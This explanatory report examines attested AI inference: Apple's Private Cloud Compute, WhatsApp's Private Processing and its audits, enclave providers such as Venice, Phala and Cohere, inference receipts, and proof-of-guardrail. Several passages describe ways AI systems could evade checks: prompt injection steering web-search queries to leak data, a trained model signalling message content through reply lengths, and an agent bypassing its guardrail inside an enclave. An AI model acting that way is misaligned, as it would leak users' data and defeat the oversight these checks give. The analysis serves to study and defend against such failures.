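Apple also records all the Google Cloud hardware in the system in a ledger that, like the transparency log, only allows additions. It is meant to counter supply-chain attacks, in which somebody alters or swaps a machine before it enters service. It could also limit the damage from physical attacks such as TEE.fail. If a machine has to appear in the ledger before it can receive requests, an attacker can't impersonate a node just by extracting a key from a similar server bought elsewhere.

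For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple bases the software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If a node needs valid statements from both, an attacker has to defeat both:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of defeating each root. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of defeating both is 0.01%. If defeating one gives the attacker a 50% chance of defeating the other, the chance of defeating both rises to 0.5%, half the risk of relying on a single root. A design error in one company's chip is unlikely to appear in another's, so the lower figure is a better guide for that kind of failure. An attacker with unsupervised physical access to the server could work on both chips, which would make the failures less independent.

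Google now operates the data centres and also makes the Titan chip, so a user worried about Google would get little reassurance from Titan and would depend on the Intel or NVIDIA root of trust instead. Apple did not specify in the announcement which pair of vendors vouches for which component.

Apple vouched for its own hardware in the original nodes, whereas this arrangement divides the power to deceive among several companies. Apple still controls the software completely, and its devices trust only software it has approved. Two roots of trust can confirm that a node is running an approved release, but both would have confirmed a release with a flaw like CVE-2026-20685.

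Outsiders have had less opportunity to test the new system. Dittmar and colleagues finished their measurements before Apple announced it, and EY's audit period had also ended by then. In June, Apple wrote that the Google Cloud nodes would move gradually towards the full set of protections during a summer preview, but it did not list which were still missing. It promised to publish all binaries and to give researchers access to live nodes through its bounty programme. It said an updated security guide and details of the research programme would follow later in the year. By 15 September, Apple had published no further post about Private Cloud Compute on its security blog.

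Apple originally promised that no user data would remain after each response. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a new contents list for the security guide that includes a "Multi-Turn Agent" for conversations and tool use, with "bounded cross-request state". Some retention between requests is expected, because an agent needs earlier turns to hold a conversation. A verifier now has to find out what the agent keeps, when it deletes that data, and whether the measured software enforces those limits.

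## WhatsApp's Private Processing and Incognito Chat

Meta makes a promise like Apple's for Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp and the separate Meta AI app. It announced the mode on 13 May 2026. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026), Meta says it doesn't save these conversations, which disappear by default. In a statement reproduced in eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, the company promises that "no one, not even Meta, can read your conversations".

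Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a group of enclaves that Meta built so that AI features could work on WhatsApp messages, which end-to-end encryption otherwise hides from Meta's servers. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated 20 October 2026) explains the design of Private Processing as a whole, so Incognito Chat may not use every feature it describes.

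Two security companies, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, examined the system before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) covers Trail of Bits' work, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) covers NCC Group's.

A chatbot needs the earlier conversation to answer a follow-up question, so in Private Processing the phone stores this history and resends it with every new message. The orchestrator, the program that receives requests inside the enclave, has no database, and the program that runs the model discards its intermediate results when a request ends. Apple's multi-turn agent may instead keep some state between requests.

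### What the phone checks

The orchestrator runs in a virtual machine that is isolated by AMD's SEV-SNP and generates a new key pair for each connection. The phone makes three checks before it sends a message.

1. It carries out the usual attestation exchange, with a fresh random number, to confirm that a genuine AMD chip signed the report for this connection. WhatsApp contains a copy of AMD's root key for this purpose.
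2. It compares the chip's firmware versions and security settings with minimum requirements stored in the app.
3. It checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has recently signed each measurement as the right kind of software, and that none of them is on a list of withdrawn versions.

If any check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending the message.

Meta releases a new base image about once a week, but a change to the app can take up to three months to reach users' devices, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues. The phone therefore has no fixed reference value for the software. It accepts any measurement *m* for which Cloudflare has signed the combination (*m*, namespace, time), where the namespace is a label for the kind of software, such as the orchestrator's base image. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare's signing key as well as AMD's.

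The AMD chip measures only the firmware, the kernel and the first start-up files. Those files contain a hash of the rest of the operating system, which measures the application, the models and other files as it loads them. Hess and colleagues reviewed this arrangement when it was still a proposal and warned that an attacker who broke out of the application's container and took over the surrounding virtual machine could make the virtual machine report false measurements for the application.

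The phone checks only the orchestrator. The orchestrator then checks the machines that run the models, using the stricter of its own requirements and the phone's. For the time *t* and the minimum firmware version *v*, this means

*t* = max(*t*_phone, *t*_enclave) and *v* = max(*v*_phone, *v*_enclave).

Signatures expire, so a host that wanted to bring back outdated software would have a reason to set the enclave's clock to an earlier date. Using the later of the enclave's time and the phone's time prevents this as long as the phone's clock is right.

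### Which logs may leave

The enclaves write logs because Meta's engineers need to know when a machine fails, so "no logging" in practice means that only approved logs can leave the enclaves.

Every log line that an application writes goes into a file that stays inside the virtual machine, where Meta cannot access it. A separate program also compares each line with an allowlist of message patterns and exports it to Meta's logging system only if it matches one, so a message that nobody anticipated stays inside the virtual machine.

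Suppose an application can log "model loaded in 4 seconds" and can also log "could not read the text: …" with part of the user's message filled in. A careful engineer would approve only the first to leave the enclave. If someone carelessly approved every line that begins with "could not read", users' text would leave too, even though every check on the phone had passed.

The list is part of the measured image, so Meta cannot change it without changing the measurement. The phone's checks therefore establish that a particular list is in force, but someone has to obtain and read the image to learn what the list permits. Each application's team writes its own list, and Meta requires a code review for every change.

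Applications can also export structured records, with separate fields for details such as the request number, the operation and the type of error. The application's own code filters each field in these records, mainly to remove sensitive text from error reports.

The filter does not apply while a virtual machine is starting up, so logs can leave the machine unrestricted and help engineers find out why it won't start. Phones cannot send messages during this setup phase because they have no key to encrypt them with. Setup ends when the machine has generated its key and linked it to the attestation, and the machine cannot re-enter setup afterward. The timing matters because anyone who found the private key in an unfiltered log could read the encrypted messages sent to the machine.

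The claim that "nothing is recorded" may not be strictly true. If an application writes part of a message to the unfiltered file inside the virtual machine, the text may remain there after the reply is sent. Meta's white paper gives no deletion time for these files, although Meta restarts the machines regularly and designs them to keep no persistent data. The claim is more accurate if "recorded" means "stored where Meta can read it".

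The filter also covers only the enclave. Hess and colleagues found that the WhatsApp app on the phone could log sensitive data about requests. Meta left this low-severity issue open and relies on code review to prevent such logging.

### Counters and diagnostics

Each application also defines counters, such as the number of requests it has handled. Meta exports these from the enclave by a separate route, without filtering them inside the enclave. Meta considers this safe because the counters contain only numbers, and it reviews which counters the applications export.

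How much a number reveals depends on what it counts. The total number of requests reveals almost nothing about any conversation. A counter that rose whenever somebody mentioned a particular illness would reveal something about the messages, though not who wrote them. An outsider would have to examine the application to rule out such a counter.

Meta also collects figures on processor, memory and disk use, but only for the whole virtual machine and at intervals it considers safe. Detailed figures taken many times a second could reveal patterns in how a single request is processed.

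Engineers cannot log in to a running machine. They can request a small, fixed set of information from a diagnostic service, which limits how often they may do so. The service's code is part of the measured image, so researchers can examine which requests it accepts. Crash reports omit any memory that the service cannot identify as program locations, since it might contain user data.

### Web search

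Web search is the largest exception to the promise. When a question needs current information, a model inside the enclave writes a search query based on the user's prompt and the conversation. The enclave sends the query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. The results go back into the enclave, where the model uses them in its answer.

Meta limits each prompt to five web search queries of up to 100 characters each, so up to 500 characters can leave per prompt. It does not attach the user's identity to a query, but the words may still identify someone. For example, a question about a named colleague's illness could produce a query containing both the name and the illness. Users can read the queries in the app and turn web search off. The white paper sets no limit on how long Meta or the search engine may keep a query.

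A search query counts as data derived from the user under Shiina and colleagues' strict definition of a record. An accurate promise for a chat with web search would therefore be that nothing leaves except approved logs, counters, diagnostic data and search queries.

Web search also weakens one of Meta's arguments about prompt injection. In the white paper's list of threats, Meta writes that features built on Private Processing "do not share any data with anyone else", and concludes that an injected instruction cannot expose data to outsiders. But with web search, the model reads text that strangers wrote and can then send out more queries. Meta acknowledges this danger elsewhere in the paper and gives prompt injection as one reason for the five-query limit.

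### What researchers can inspect

Meta divides the files that its enclaves load into auditable and private ones. It promises to release the auditable files to eligible researchers. These include the compiled programs, the lists of withdrawn versions (revocation lists) and the identities of the machines allowed to run the service. The models and the system prompts (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) stay private.

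Researchers can look for approved log patterns, counters and code that stores messages. They may have to wait, typically up to 90 days, to inspect a release that contains a security fix a supplier has not yet made public. As with Apple's service, they cannot rebuild the programs from published source code, so they must inspect the compiled versions.

The log contains only hashes of the private files. A hash can show that a model is the one Meta registered, but not how it behaves. This gap is less serious for claims about storage, because a model cannot open a file or a network connection unless the surrounding program gives it a way to. The model's weights are numbers that the measured software reads, and Meta stores them in a file format designed not to run code when loaded.

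However, models and prompts influence some of what leaves the enclave. Meta relies on them to put as little as possible into each search query, and outsiders cannot read the prompts to check how well this works. A model also determines the length of its reply, which encryption does not hide. Hess and colleagues pointed out that a specially trained model could use unusual lengths to signal that a message contained certain words. Meta agreed that this was possible but considered the impact low, and had not made a change by the end of the review.

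For private files, Meta hashed the contents of the files in a folder but not their names. Two folders whose files had the same contents but different names could therefore have the same hash, even though the software would use the files differently. Hess and colleagues advised packing each folder into a single file and hashing that. Their summary lists the problem as resolved, but their detailed results list it as unresolved and include Meta's reply that private files cannot introduce unmeasured code.

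Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested depositing the private files with an independent party. If people later questioned what a model or prompt had done, that party could check its copy against the hash and show what the enclave had been running.

### Cloudflare's log

Meta describes Cloudflare's record of approved software as an append-only log. Meta adds in a footnote to the white paper that the record is "a simple log maintained by a third party" and is not based on a Merkle tree.

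In a log built on a Merkle tree, the operator can prove that an entry belongs to the same list that other readers see. Cloudflare's signature proves only that Cloudflare signed a particular hash. Bakos Lang and colleagues asked Meta to stop using the term "inclusion proof" for these signatures, because specialists would expect the stronger guarantee.

Cloudflare gives each signature a number, called an epoch, which rises by one each time. When Hess and colleagues examined the log, nothing tied one epoch to the next. Cloudflare could have shown one hash for an epoch to a researcher in March and a different hash for the same epoch to another researcher in June. The two would have noticed only if they had compared that particular epoch. Hess and colleagues recommended calculating each new log value from the previous one:

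*D*(*x* + 1) = SHA256(*D*(*x*), *T*(*x* + 1))

Here *D*(*x*) is the value of the log at epoch *x*, and *T*(*x* + 1) is the next entry. A change to any old entry would alter every later value, so two researchers with the same latest value could be sure they had the same history.

Meta replied that cheating would require two companies to cooperate, and promised cryptographic verification in future versions. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. Users are protected by the damage Cloudflare's reputation would suffer if it were caught helping to deceive them.

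### Expiry and revocation

A signature that never expired would let a dishonest host run an old, vulnerable version indefinitely. The phone therefore accepts a signature only if

*t* − *t*_signed ≤ *L*,

where *t* is the current time and *L* is the lifetime for that namespace. Lifetimes are in the order of weeks for base images and months for models. In the 2025 review, base images expired after three weeks.

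Meta can withdraw a version sooner by adding it to the revocation list. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare signs each list with a signature that is valid for 24 hours. A host that kept presenting a list signed just before the withdrawal could therefore use the withdrawn version for up to a day.

Meta itself maintains the list, so revocation protects users against outside attackers and disloyal employees, but not against a version that Meta as a company wants to keep running.

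### What an inactive namespace would mean

Suppose a researcher watching the public log found a namespace inactive, meaning its epoch number had stopped rising. This could be normal for a model, because Meta updates its models irregularly, but it would be strange for the revocation list, which should receive a new signature every three hours.

There could be other harmless explanations. The white paper names 12 production namespaces, and Hess and colleagues mention separate test logs, so a namespace outside those 12 might belong to a test or a retired service. The namespace might also have nothing to do with AI, since Meta sends outsiders to an interface that, according to Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*, is for checking the public keys of encrypted messaging apps.

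A more worrying explanation would be that phones were receiving valid signatures that did not appear in the public log. A phone checks the signature it receives from the enclave and does not need to check the log, so the service could continue normally while the log gained no new entries. Researchers then could not tell which software had handled users' messages.

Even in that case, the inactive namespace would show only that outsiders had lost their means of checking, not that Meta had stored a conversation or run unapproved software.

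WhatsApp can produce a report on the user's phone about each use of Private Processing, although this is off by default. The report contains the attestation and the namespace, epoch and time of Cloudflare's signature. Given a user's report, a researcher could look up the same epoch in the public log. A missing entry or a different hash would be much stronger evidence of a problem than an inactive namespace. However, the report also contains the messages and replies, so saving it creates the kind of record that Incognito Chat is meant to avoid.

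### The audits before launch

Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on Private Processing in February 2025, with access to the source code and to working machines. They returned in April and May to check Meta's fixes. Hess and colleagues list 28 issues.

| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
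| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The consultants found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or that the system kept data afterwards. This is useful evidence that the promise is kept, but they did not review the log filter, which is the main means of enforcing it.

NCC Group's review did cover logging. Its team spent 115 person-days on the system in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16 and accepted the risk of four, and one remained open because the fix depended on planned work. Two of the fixed findings concerned the log filter, one about unusual characters in exported logs and the other about a fragile approach to filtering. The team also concluded that the system kept no user data after processing.

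Meta only partly fixed two high-severity issues from the Trail of Bits review, one of which was the lack of reproducible builds. It introduced an automated build process that records where each program comes from, which makes it harder for a single employee to make a change unnoticed. This helps Meta's reviewers more than outsiders, who still can't match the programs to source code.

The phone's checks also did not tie the attestation to a machine in Meta's possession. A genuine AMD chip anywhere could have produced an acceptable report, which is a problem if someone extracts a chip's signing key through a physical attack. Meta now publishes a hash of each authorised chip's certificate in Cloudflare's log. Outsiders can check whether a known compromised chip is on the list, but they cannot confirm that Meta has the listed chips or that nobody has tampered with them.

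Trail of Bits and NCC Group found several of the same problems, including missing checks on firmware versions and on the age of signatures. Only Trail of Bits reported that a host could use its description of the hardware to interfere with an enclave, and only NCC Group reported that a host could add network connections that might let data out. Further reviews would probably have found more problems.

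Both audits also predate Incognito Chat. NCC Group examined a service that summarised text messages with a small model, Llama 3 8B. The team considered prompt injection a minor risk because the model had no access to sensitive functions. That conclusion doesn't apply to a chat with web search turned on, because web search gives the model a way to send information out.

### Inputs that the measurement left out

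Several of the most serious flaws would have left the attestation valid. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) traces two of them to data that the enclave loaded without measuring it.

The virtual machine read a file of settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. Some settings can make a program load additional code, so an employee with access to the host could have run unapproved code that recorded messages. The designers had assumed that approved software would behave as expected whatever the file contained. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of settings and restricts the length and characters of their values. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that Meta did not add the settings to the measurement because they describe parts of its network that can change quickly.

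The enclave also accepted the host's description of the available hardware without checking it. A dishonest host could have used a false description to reach memory that the enclave was supposed to protect. Meta replaced the start-up software with a version that checks the description against an expected hash, and that hash is now part of the measurement.

Apple's start-up flaw, CVE-2026-20685, had a similar cause. Trail of Bits advises developers to treat an input as potentially hostile when measuring it is impractical, as with Meta's settings.

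Meta's virtual machines had a similar flaw in how they handled the graphics processors that run the models. They switched on the processor's protected mode but did not request an attestation from it, so a device imitating a protected processor could have received users' messages. The virtual machines now check NVIDIA's certificates and measurements before they start the service.

### Firmware that reported its own version

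AMD regularly fixes security flaws in its firmware, and the phone is supposed to reject chips running old versions. Before the audit, the phone accepted the version number in the attestation report without verifying it, so compromised old firmware could have passed the check by reporting a newer version.

AMD's design already contained better evidence. The chip derives its signing key from a secret value and the installed firmware versions, in effect

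*K* = f(secret, versions).

Each firmware version produces a different key, and AMD issues a certificate that links each key to its version. The phone now compares the version number in the report with the one in the certificate. Old firmware that claims to be new would need the newer version's key to pass this check. Hess and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the chip's earliest start-up code may be able to obtain the keys for later versions too, so the repair depends on that code being secure.

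### Attestations that could be used again

Before the audit, the attestation report contained no random number from the phone, and the phone treated any valid report as describing the machine it was connected to at that moment. An attacker who had broken into an enclave once could therefore have kept its report and private key and used them to impersonate the enclave later. A brief break-in that might otherwise have exposed a single session could have given the attacker access to many users' messages for as long as phones accepted the old report.

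Meta now includes a random number from each new connection in the report, and the phone rejects a report with the wrong number. An attacker who controls an enclave can still read messages, but can't reuse the enclave's old reports after losing control of it.

The phone's check of Cloudflare's signatures had a similar gap, because it covered neither their age nor their namespace. The phone could have accepted software registered only in a test log that nobody was watching. The fixed app contains a list of trusted namespaces and enforces the signatures' expiry dates.

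Trail of Bits writes that negative testing could have caught many of these flaws. In such a test, developers supply an old report, a false version number or a signature from the wrong log, and confirm that the phone does not connect. Tests with a working enclave would not have exposed the missing checks, because the phone would have connected with or without them.

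## What customers of attested AI services can check

Apple and Meta each supply both the AI service and the app that checks it. Developers and businesses that rent a model through an API can choose their own checking software, and a few smaller companies now sell them access to models that run in enclaves. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Juraj Bednar, August 2026) examines the attestations of one such service, Venice.

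### No retention and no access

Under a zero data retention contract, the operator can read the customer's text while processing it but promises to keep nothing afterwards. Its staff could therefore read prompts as they arrive without breaking the promise. Zero operator access is a technical claim that the operator never has the text in readable form. If that claim is true, the operator could store the encrypted messages for years without being able to read them.

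Attestation lets customers test, at least in part, a provider's claim that it has no access to their data. Customers cannot observe a provider deleting data, though they can enforce a contract in court or ask for an audit. According to Ansari, OpenAI's API keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days unless the customer has arranged otherwise. A court can also order a provider to keep data it promised to delete, as happened to OpenAI.

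Venice sells several levels of privacy, and Bednar describes the one it calls "private" as mostly contractual. Venice also offers models in enclaves, but its *TEE & E2EE Models* warns that an ordinary request to one of these still reaches Venice's servers in readable form. If the customer also uses end-to-end encryption, the customer's computer encrypts the prompt for the enclave, and Venice relays only ciphertext. A customer who knows only that a model "runs in an enclave" therefore can't rule out that Venice has access to the prompt.

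### What Bednar could verify

Bednar wrote venice-e2ee-proxy, a program that handles this encryption on the customer's computer. Five days before his article, he posted a fuller list of findings on the social network Nostr as Juraj (2026). For the audit, he used spare Venice credits and tried out a new AI model, Qwen 3.8-Max, then had Claude Opus 5 verify the results. Neither piece mentions a job with the companies involved or payment from them. His program is useful only if people use Venice, so he had little to gain from finding fault with the service.

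An encrypted prompt takes this route:

1. The proxy checks the attestation of a gateway, an enclave on Intel hardware, and encrypts the prompt to the gateway's key.
2. Venice passes the ciphertext to the gateway, which another company, Phala, operates.
3. The gateway decrypts the prompt. It requests an attestation from the next machine, an inference router, and ties its connection to the key in that attestation.
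4. The router forwards the prompt to a machine with graphics processors, which runs the model.

The customer never connects to the router, so the gateway has to check it on the customer's behalf. The customer can rely on this check because the gateway's attestation covers the code that does the checking. The gateway also signs a receipt containing a hash of the router's attestation. Bednar downloaded that attestation and checked it against Intel's certificates himself. He concluded that Venice cannot read prompts sent this way.

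### What the attestation left open

Bednar could not rule out that Phala has access to the gateway. The gateway's start-up script can install a key that lets an administrator log in remotely and read every prompt passing through. An encrypted setting determines whether the script installs the key, and the attestation is the same either way. Meta's enclaves had a similar weakness when they read unmeasured settings. The gateway also runs a development version of its operating system, with remote login switched on. Phala has not published that version, so outsiders cannot rebuild it to see what runs at start-up.

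The software on the last machine is another serious gap. The chain confirms that the graphics processor is a genuine NVIDIA chip, but nobody has measured the program that sends it prompts, and that program could log them. Bednar considers these two gaps the most important for confidentiality.

If the router fails the gateway's check, the gateway records the failure in the receipt and sends the prompt anyway. The gateway can instead refuse to forward the prompt, but this protection is off on the route that Venice uses, and Venice's API rejects requests that try to turn it on. Customers can therefore discover a failure only after the gateway has sent their prompt. They also can't tell whether the router's attestation is current, because the gateway doesn't publish the random number it sent.

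The gateway compiles its own program each time it starts. Its measurement identifies the source code and the build instructions, but the build also uses cached files that the measurement leaves out. If someone altered those files, the program could differ from the published source while the measurement stayed the same. Compiling the program once and measuring the result would fix this.

The attestation covers the logging settings, which permit public logs and detailed error messages that could expose fragments of failed requests. Attestation worked as intended here, since it gave customers reliable evidence of settings that weaken the promise not to log.

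The model's weights are also outside the measurement. Bednar treats this as a question of correctness, because a substituted model might give worse answers but would not leak the prompt. That is reasonable for a claim about records, but a substitution still matters to customers paying for a particular model. The researcher Andrew Miller's dashboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, records a case from 5 May 2026 in which a client asked NEAR AI, another enclave provider, for a DeepSeek model and got a Qwen model.

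Phala had announced in March that neither its node operators nor Venice could see users' prompts. Bednar's evidence supports the claim about Venice but leaves the one about Phala unproven, although he found no sign that anyone at Phala had read a prompt. NEAR AI (2026), which also runs models for Venice, made a similar claim that month about its own enclaves. Bednar's findings concern the Phala gateway and don't automatically apply to NEAR AI's enclaves.

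Miller's dashboard gives some independent support for Bednar's findings. In May it showed the same kind of development system, with a way to install an administrator's key, behind Phala models sold through RedPill. Phala could have switched to an existing production version without remote login, and without changing its other settings. Three months later, Bednar still found a development version on Venice's route. Venice, Phala and NEAR AI do not appear to have publicly replied to his findings or announced a repair.

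The dashboard also shows that customers can't always get an attestation. In a May snapshot, one of the four Venice models it tested passed overall. Requests for two others timed out, and the fourth had no attestation available. A client that sends nothing until the checks pass could not have used those three.

### Who does the checking

Venice's attestation reply includes a field called `verified`, which shows whether the evidence passed Venice's own check. The sample code in Venice's documentation reads this field, checks that the reply contains the customer's random number, and then encrypts to the key in the reply. Venice's server writes all of these values, so a customer who copies the code is trusting Venice, and a dishonest relay could insert its own key. Venice advises customers to check the signed Intel evidence themselves in production, as Bednar's proxy does.

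On 12 August, NEAR AI (2026) called this an industry-wide problem in which "the operator attests, the operator verifies" and the customer has to accept the result. NEAR AI was promoting its own solution, but the complaint fits Venice's sample code well. NEAR AI now sends the evidence from its enclaves to Intel's checking service, Intel Trust Authority, which returns a signed token if the evidence passes. Other systems can act on the token. For example, a company's key store could release a decryption key only to a machine with a valid token.

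The token shows that the machine is a genuine Intel enclave whose trusted computing base matches Intel's expected values. The gateway in the Venice check was also a genuine Intel enclave, but its operator might still have been able to log in, which contradicts NEAR AI's claim that "an environment proven intact is an environment its operator cannot read". Someone also has to compare the software's measurement with code that people have examined. Customers can do this themselves with the raw evidence NEAR AI publishes.

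Using Intel as the checker adds limited independence, because the customer already depends on Intel's hardware and signing keys. Intel runs the checking service in enclaves that produce their own attestations, which offers some protection against a rogue employee or a break-in at the service. The customer's software must also check the signature on the token. According to Miller's dashboard, Phala's verification program was reading Intel and NVIDIA tokens in May without checking their signatures, so a forged token would have passed.

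Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gives customers a program that does the checking on their own machines. It comes with the encrypted version of Model Vault, a service that reserves a model for a single customer. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, if the server has an AMD processor, the program carries out the usual attestation exchange itself. It sends the graphics processor's evidence to NVIDIA, which compares it with its own reference values and signs the result. The program takes the expected measurements from a policy for an approved version of the software and installs a policy only if it has a valid signature linked to a public log.

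On servers with Intel processors, Intel Trust Authority does most of this checking and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. The customer's program checks Intel's signature on the token. Cohere registers its policy with Intel in advance, so the token covers Cohere's software as well as Intel's platform.

Cohere wrote both the software in the enclave and the program customers use to check it. Customers control where the enclave's measurements are compared with the expected values, but they still need a reason to trust those values. Cohere states that the code is open source and that its builds are reproducible, which would let customers derive the values themselves. But Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that the release of the full serving software was still planned when the service launched on 16 September. Customers should find out whether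 the source for their version is available, and have someone rebuild it, before treating a match as evidence that the software keeps no logs.

### How widely attested inference is available

Most customers of the largest providers had no attestation evidence to check in 2026. Ansari compared documentation dated 22 May from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, and found that none offered attested inference through its API. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves but had not connected them to their hosted model services in a way that customers could verify. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions, since the technology exists. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure on the grounds that its OpenAI service largely duplicates OpenAI's own, so the finding does not cover it.

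Cohere's service is one change since then. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI also said in November that it was testing private inference. That is still some way from offering a service that any customer can verify. The existing market is also small. OpenRouter, which distributes requests among many AI providers, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and Miller estimates that enclave-based providers process at most 0.5% of them.

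Miller also describes a way to test providers without attestation. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter disconnected three providers as a result, apparently including Phala. If someone uses a planted secret, text from the prompt must have leaked, though the disconnection alone does not show which machine leaked it. The test reveals much less if nobody uses the secret, because a copy may still be stored in a log.

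### The 2025 design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic

Anthropic had considered how to build such a service more than a year earlier. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which Anthropic wrote with the AI security company Pattern Labs, presents design principles and a reference design but does not describe a deployed service. Almost a year later, Ansari found no confidential inference described in Anthropic's documentation.

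The design has to protect both the customer's text and the developer's model. The enclave holds a general-purpose program that contains no secrets. An outside key service checks the enclave's attestation and then releases the key to the encrypted model weights. The customer encrypts the prompt to a key that only the enclave holds. The developer can therefore publish the program without revealing the model, which removes one common reason for keeping such code private.

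A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats as optional the ability of customers to audit what the program does with their text, including whether it saves or logs anything. Customers who can't do this have to trust the model's developer, though their text might still be safe. Customers can't inspect the source code if it is shared only between the developer and the cloud company. The paper recommends reproducible builds or an expert comparison to verify that the compiled program matches its source code.

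The paper also notes that, even with encryption, cloud company staff who cannot log in to an enclave may have administrative tools that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure the service. Limits on these tools are hard for outsiders to verify. Amazon had a third party examine them for its Nitro system.

### A receipt for each answer

An attestation describes a machine, usually as it was when it started, but doesn't identify which conversations the machine handled. The receipts that Bednar used help identify them, and Phala's *Private Inference* advertises a receipt with every response. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for receipts. It is an Internet-Draft, not a standard, and expires on 6 January 2027. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

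The program in the enclave issues one receipt per request and signs it with a key *k* that it uses for nothing else. In simplified form:

receipt = Sign_*k*(H(model), H(request), H(response), H(attestation), measurements, time)

A customer who has kept the request and response can hash them and compare the hashes with those in the receipt. The customer must also obtain the attestation, run the usual checks on it and confirm that it contains the public half of *k*. Without these steps, the receipt shows only that somebody with a key signed it.

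A signed receipt can still contain false information, because the program itself reports some fields, including the time and whether it is running in "production" or "evaluation" mode. Tsyrulnikov allows a verifier to reject a receipt marked "evaluation" but forbids it to treat "production" as a sign of security, because a dishonest program could falsely report that mode.

A receipt cannot show that no other copy of the conversation exists. If two programs were identical except that one also saved every request to disk, both would sign the same hashes of the model, request and response for the same conversation. Only the measurements and the attestation could reveal the difference, and the customer can check those without a receipt. Tsyrulnikov excludes proof of deletion from the format's goals. The format also cannot prove that a set of receipts is complete, so an operator could process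 a request and never hand over its receipt.

The software for the format is still at the demonstration stage and performs the full check only for Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The format does not cover graphics processors, so customers of a large model would have to verify those separately.

Receipts can also reveal something about a conversation. If a request is short and predictable, such as a yes-or-no question, anyone who sees its hash can hash likely requests until one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but then an auditor needs that value to check the receipt. An operator that promises to keep no record would also need to say whether it keeps the receipts.

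## Proof-of-guardrail: showing that a safety check ran

A developer who runs an AI agent as a public bot can tell users that a safety filter checks every answer. Users can't see whether this is true, and the developer may want to keep the agent's instructions secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this situation. It lets a remote user confirm that an answer passed through a particular open-source guardrail while the agent stays private.

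### A public wrapper around a private agent

The enclave measures a public wrapper program *f*, which contains the guardrail *g*, its settings and the code that passes messages to and from the agent. The developer supplies their agent *A* later, as a secret input.

1. The enclave starts *f*, and the platform records its measurement *m*.
2. The developer loads *A*. The agent can reach a language model only through *f*, so *g* can check every request, tool call and answer.
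3. A user sends a request *x*, and the guarded agent produces an answer *r*.
4. The platform signs *s* = Sign_K(*m*, H(*x*, *r*)), and *f* returns this with the answer.
5. The user checks the signature, works out the expected *m* from the published source of *f*, and compares the signed hash with a hash of *x* and *r*.

An edited guardrail would change *m*, and an edited answer would no longer match the hash. The user can do all of these checks without seeing *A*.

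The developer can still read the conversation. Jin and colleagues assume that the developer usually relays the messages, for example when the bot answers on the developer's own social media account. A valid proof therefore doesn't show whether the developer keeps a record of them.

Jin and colleagues tested the system by running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and replies on chat platforms, inside Amazon's Nitro enclaves. In a demonstration on Telegram, a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched cryptocurrency token. The bot advised against it and attested its answer. This version signs a hash of the answer alone, so the proof doesn't show which question the answer belongs to. A developer could present a "yes" given to a harmless question as the reply to a risky one, and the proof would still be valid. The general design prevents this by including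 the request in the hash.

### Tampering, delay and price

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 trials, and the answer in another 100. The user's checks detected every change, as expected of checks that use hashes and signatures.

None of these trials involved an agent trying to avoid the guardrail from inside the enclave. The measurement doesn't cover *A*, so if *A* could run its own commands there, it might bypass *g* without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the secret part to text prompts that cannot run as code.

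The paper reports an average added delay of 34%. This matches the mean of the two steps in its content-safety test, but the mean of all four steps timed is about 30%. In the content-safety test, generating an answer took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw, mainly because a Nitro enclave holds its whole system in memory. Over a 30-day month, the developer would pay about $138 instead of $7, plus the cost of the language models. That is a lot for a hobby project, but a business that needs its customers' trust could easily afford it.

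### A guardrail that missed almost half

For content safety, Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On examples from ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, it flagged 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe.

A user who holds a valid proof mainly wants to know how likely a text is to be unsafe even though it passed. If *u* is the share of all texts that are unsafe, the answer is

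P(unsafe | passed) = 0.46*u* / (0.46*u* + 0.89(1 − *u*)),

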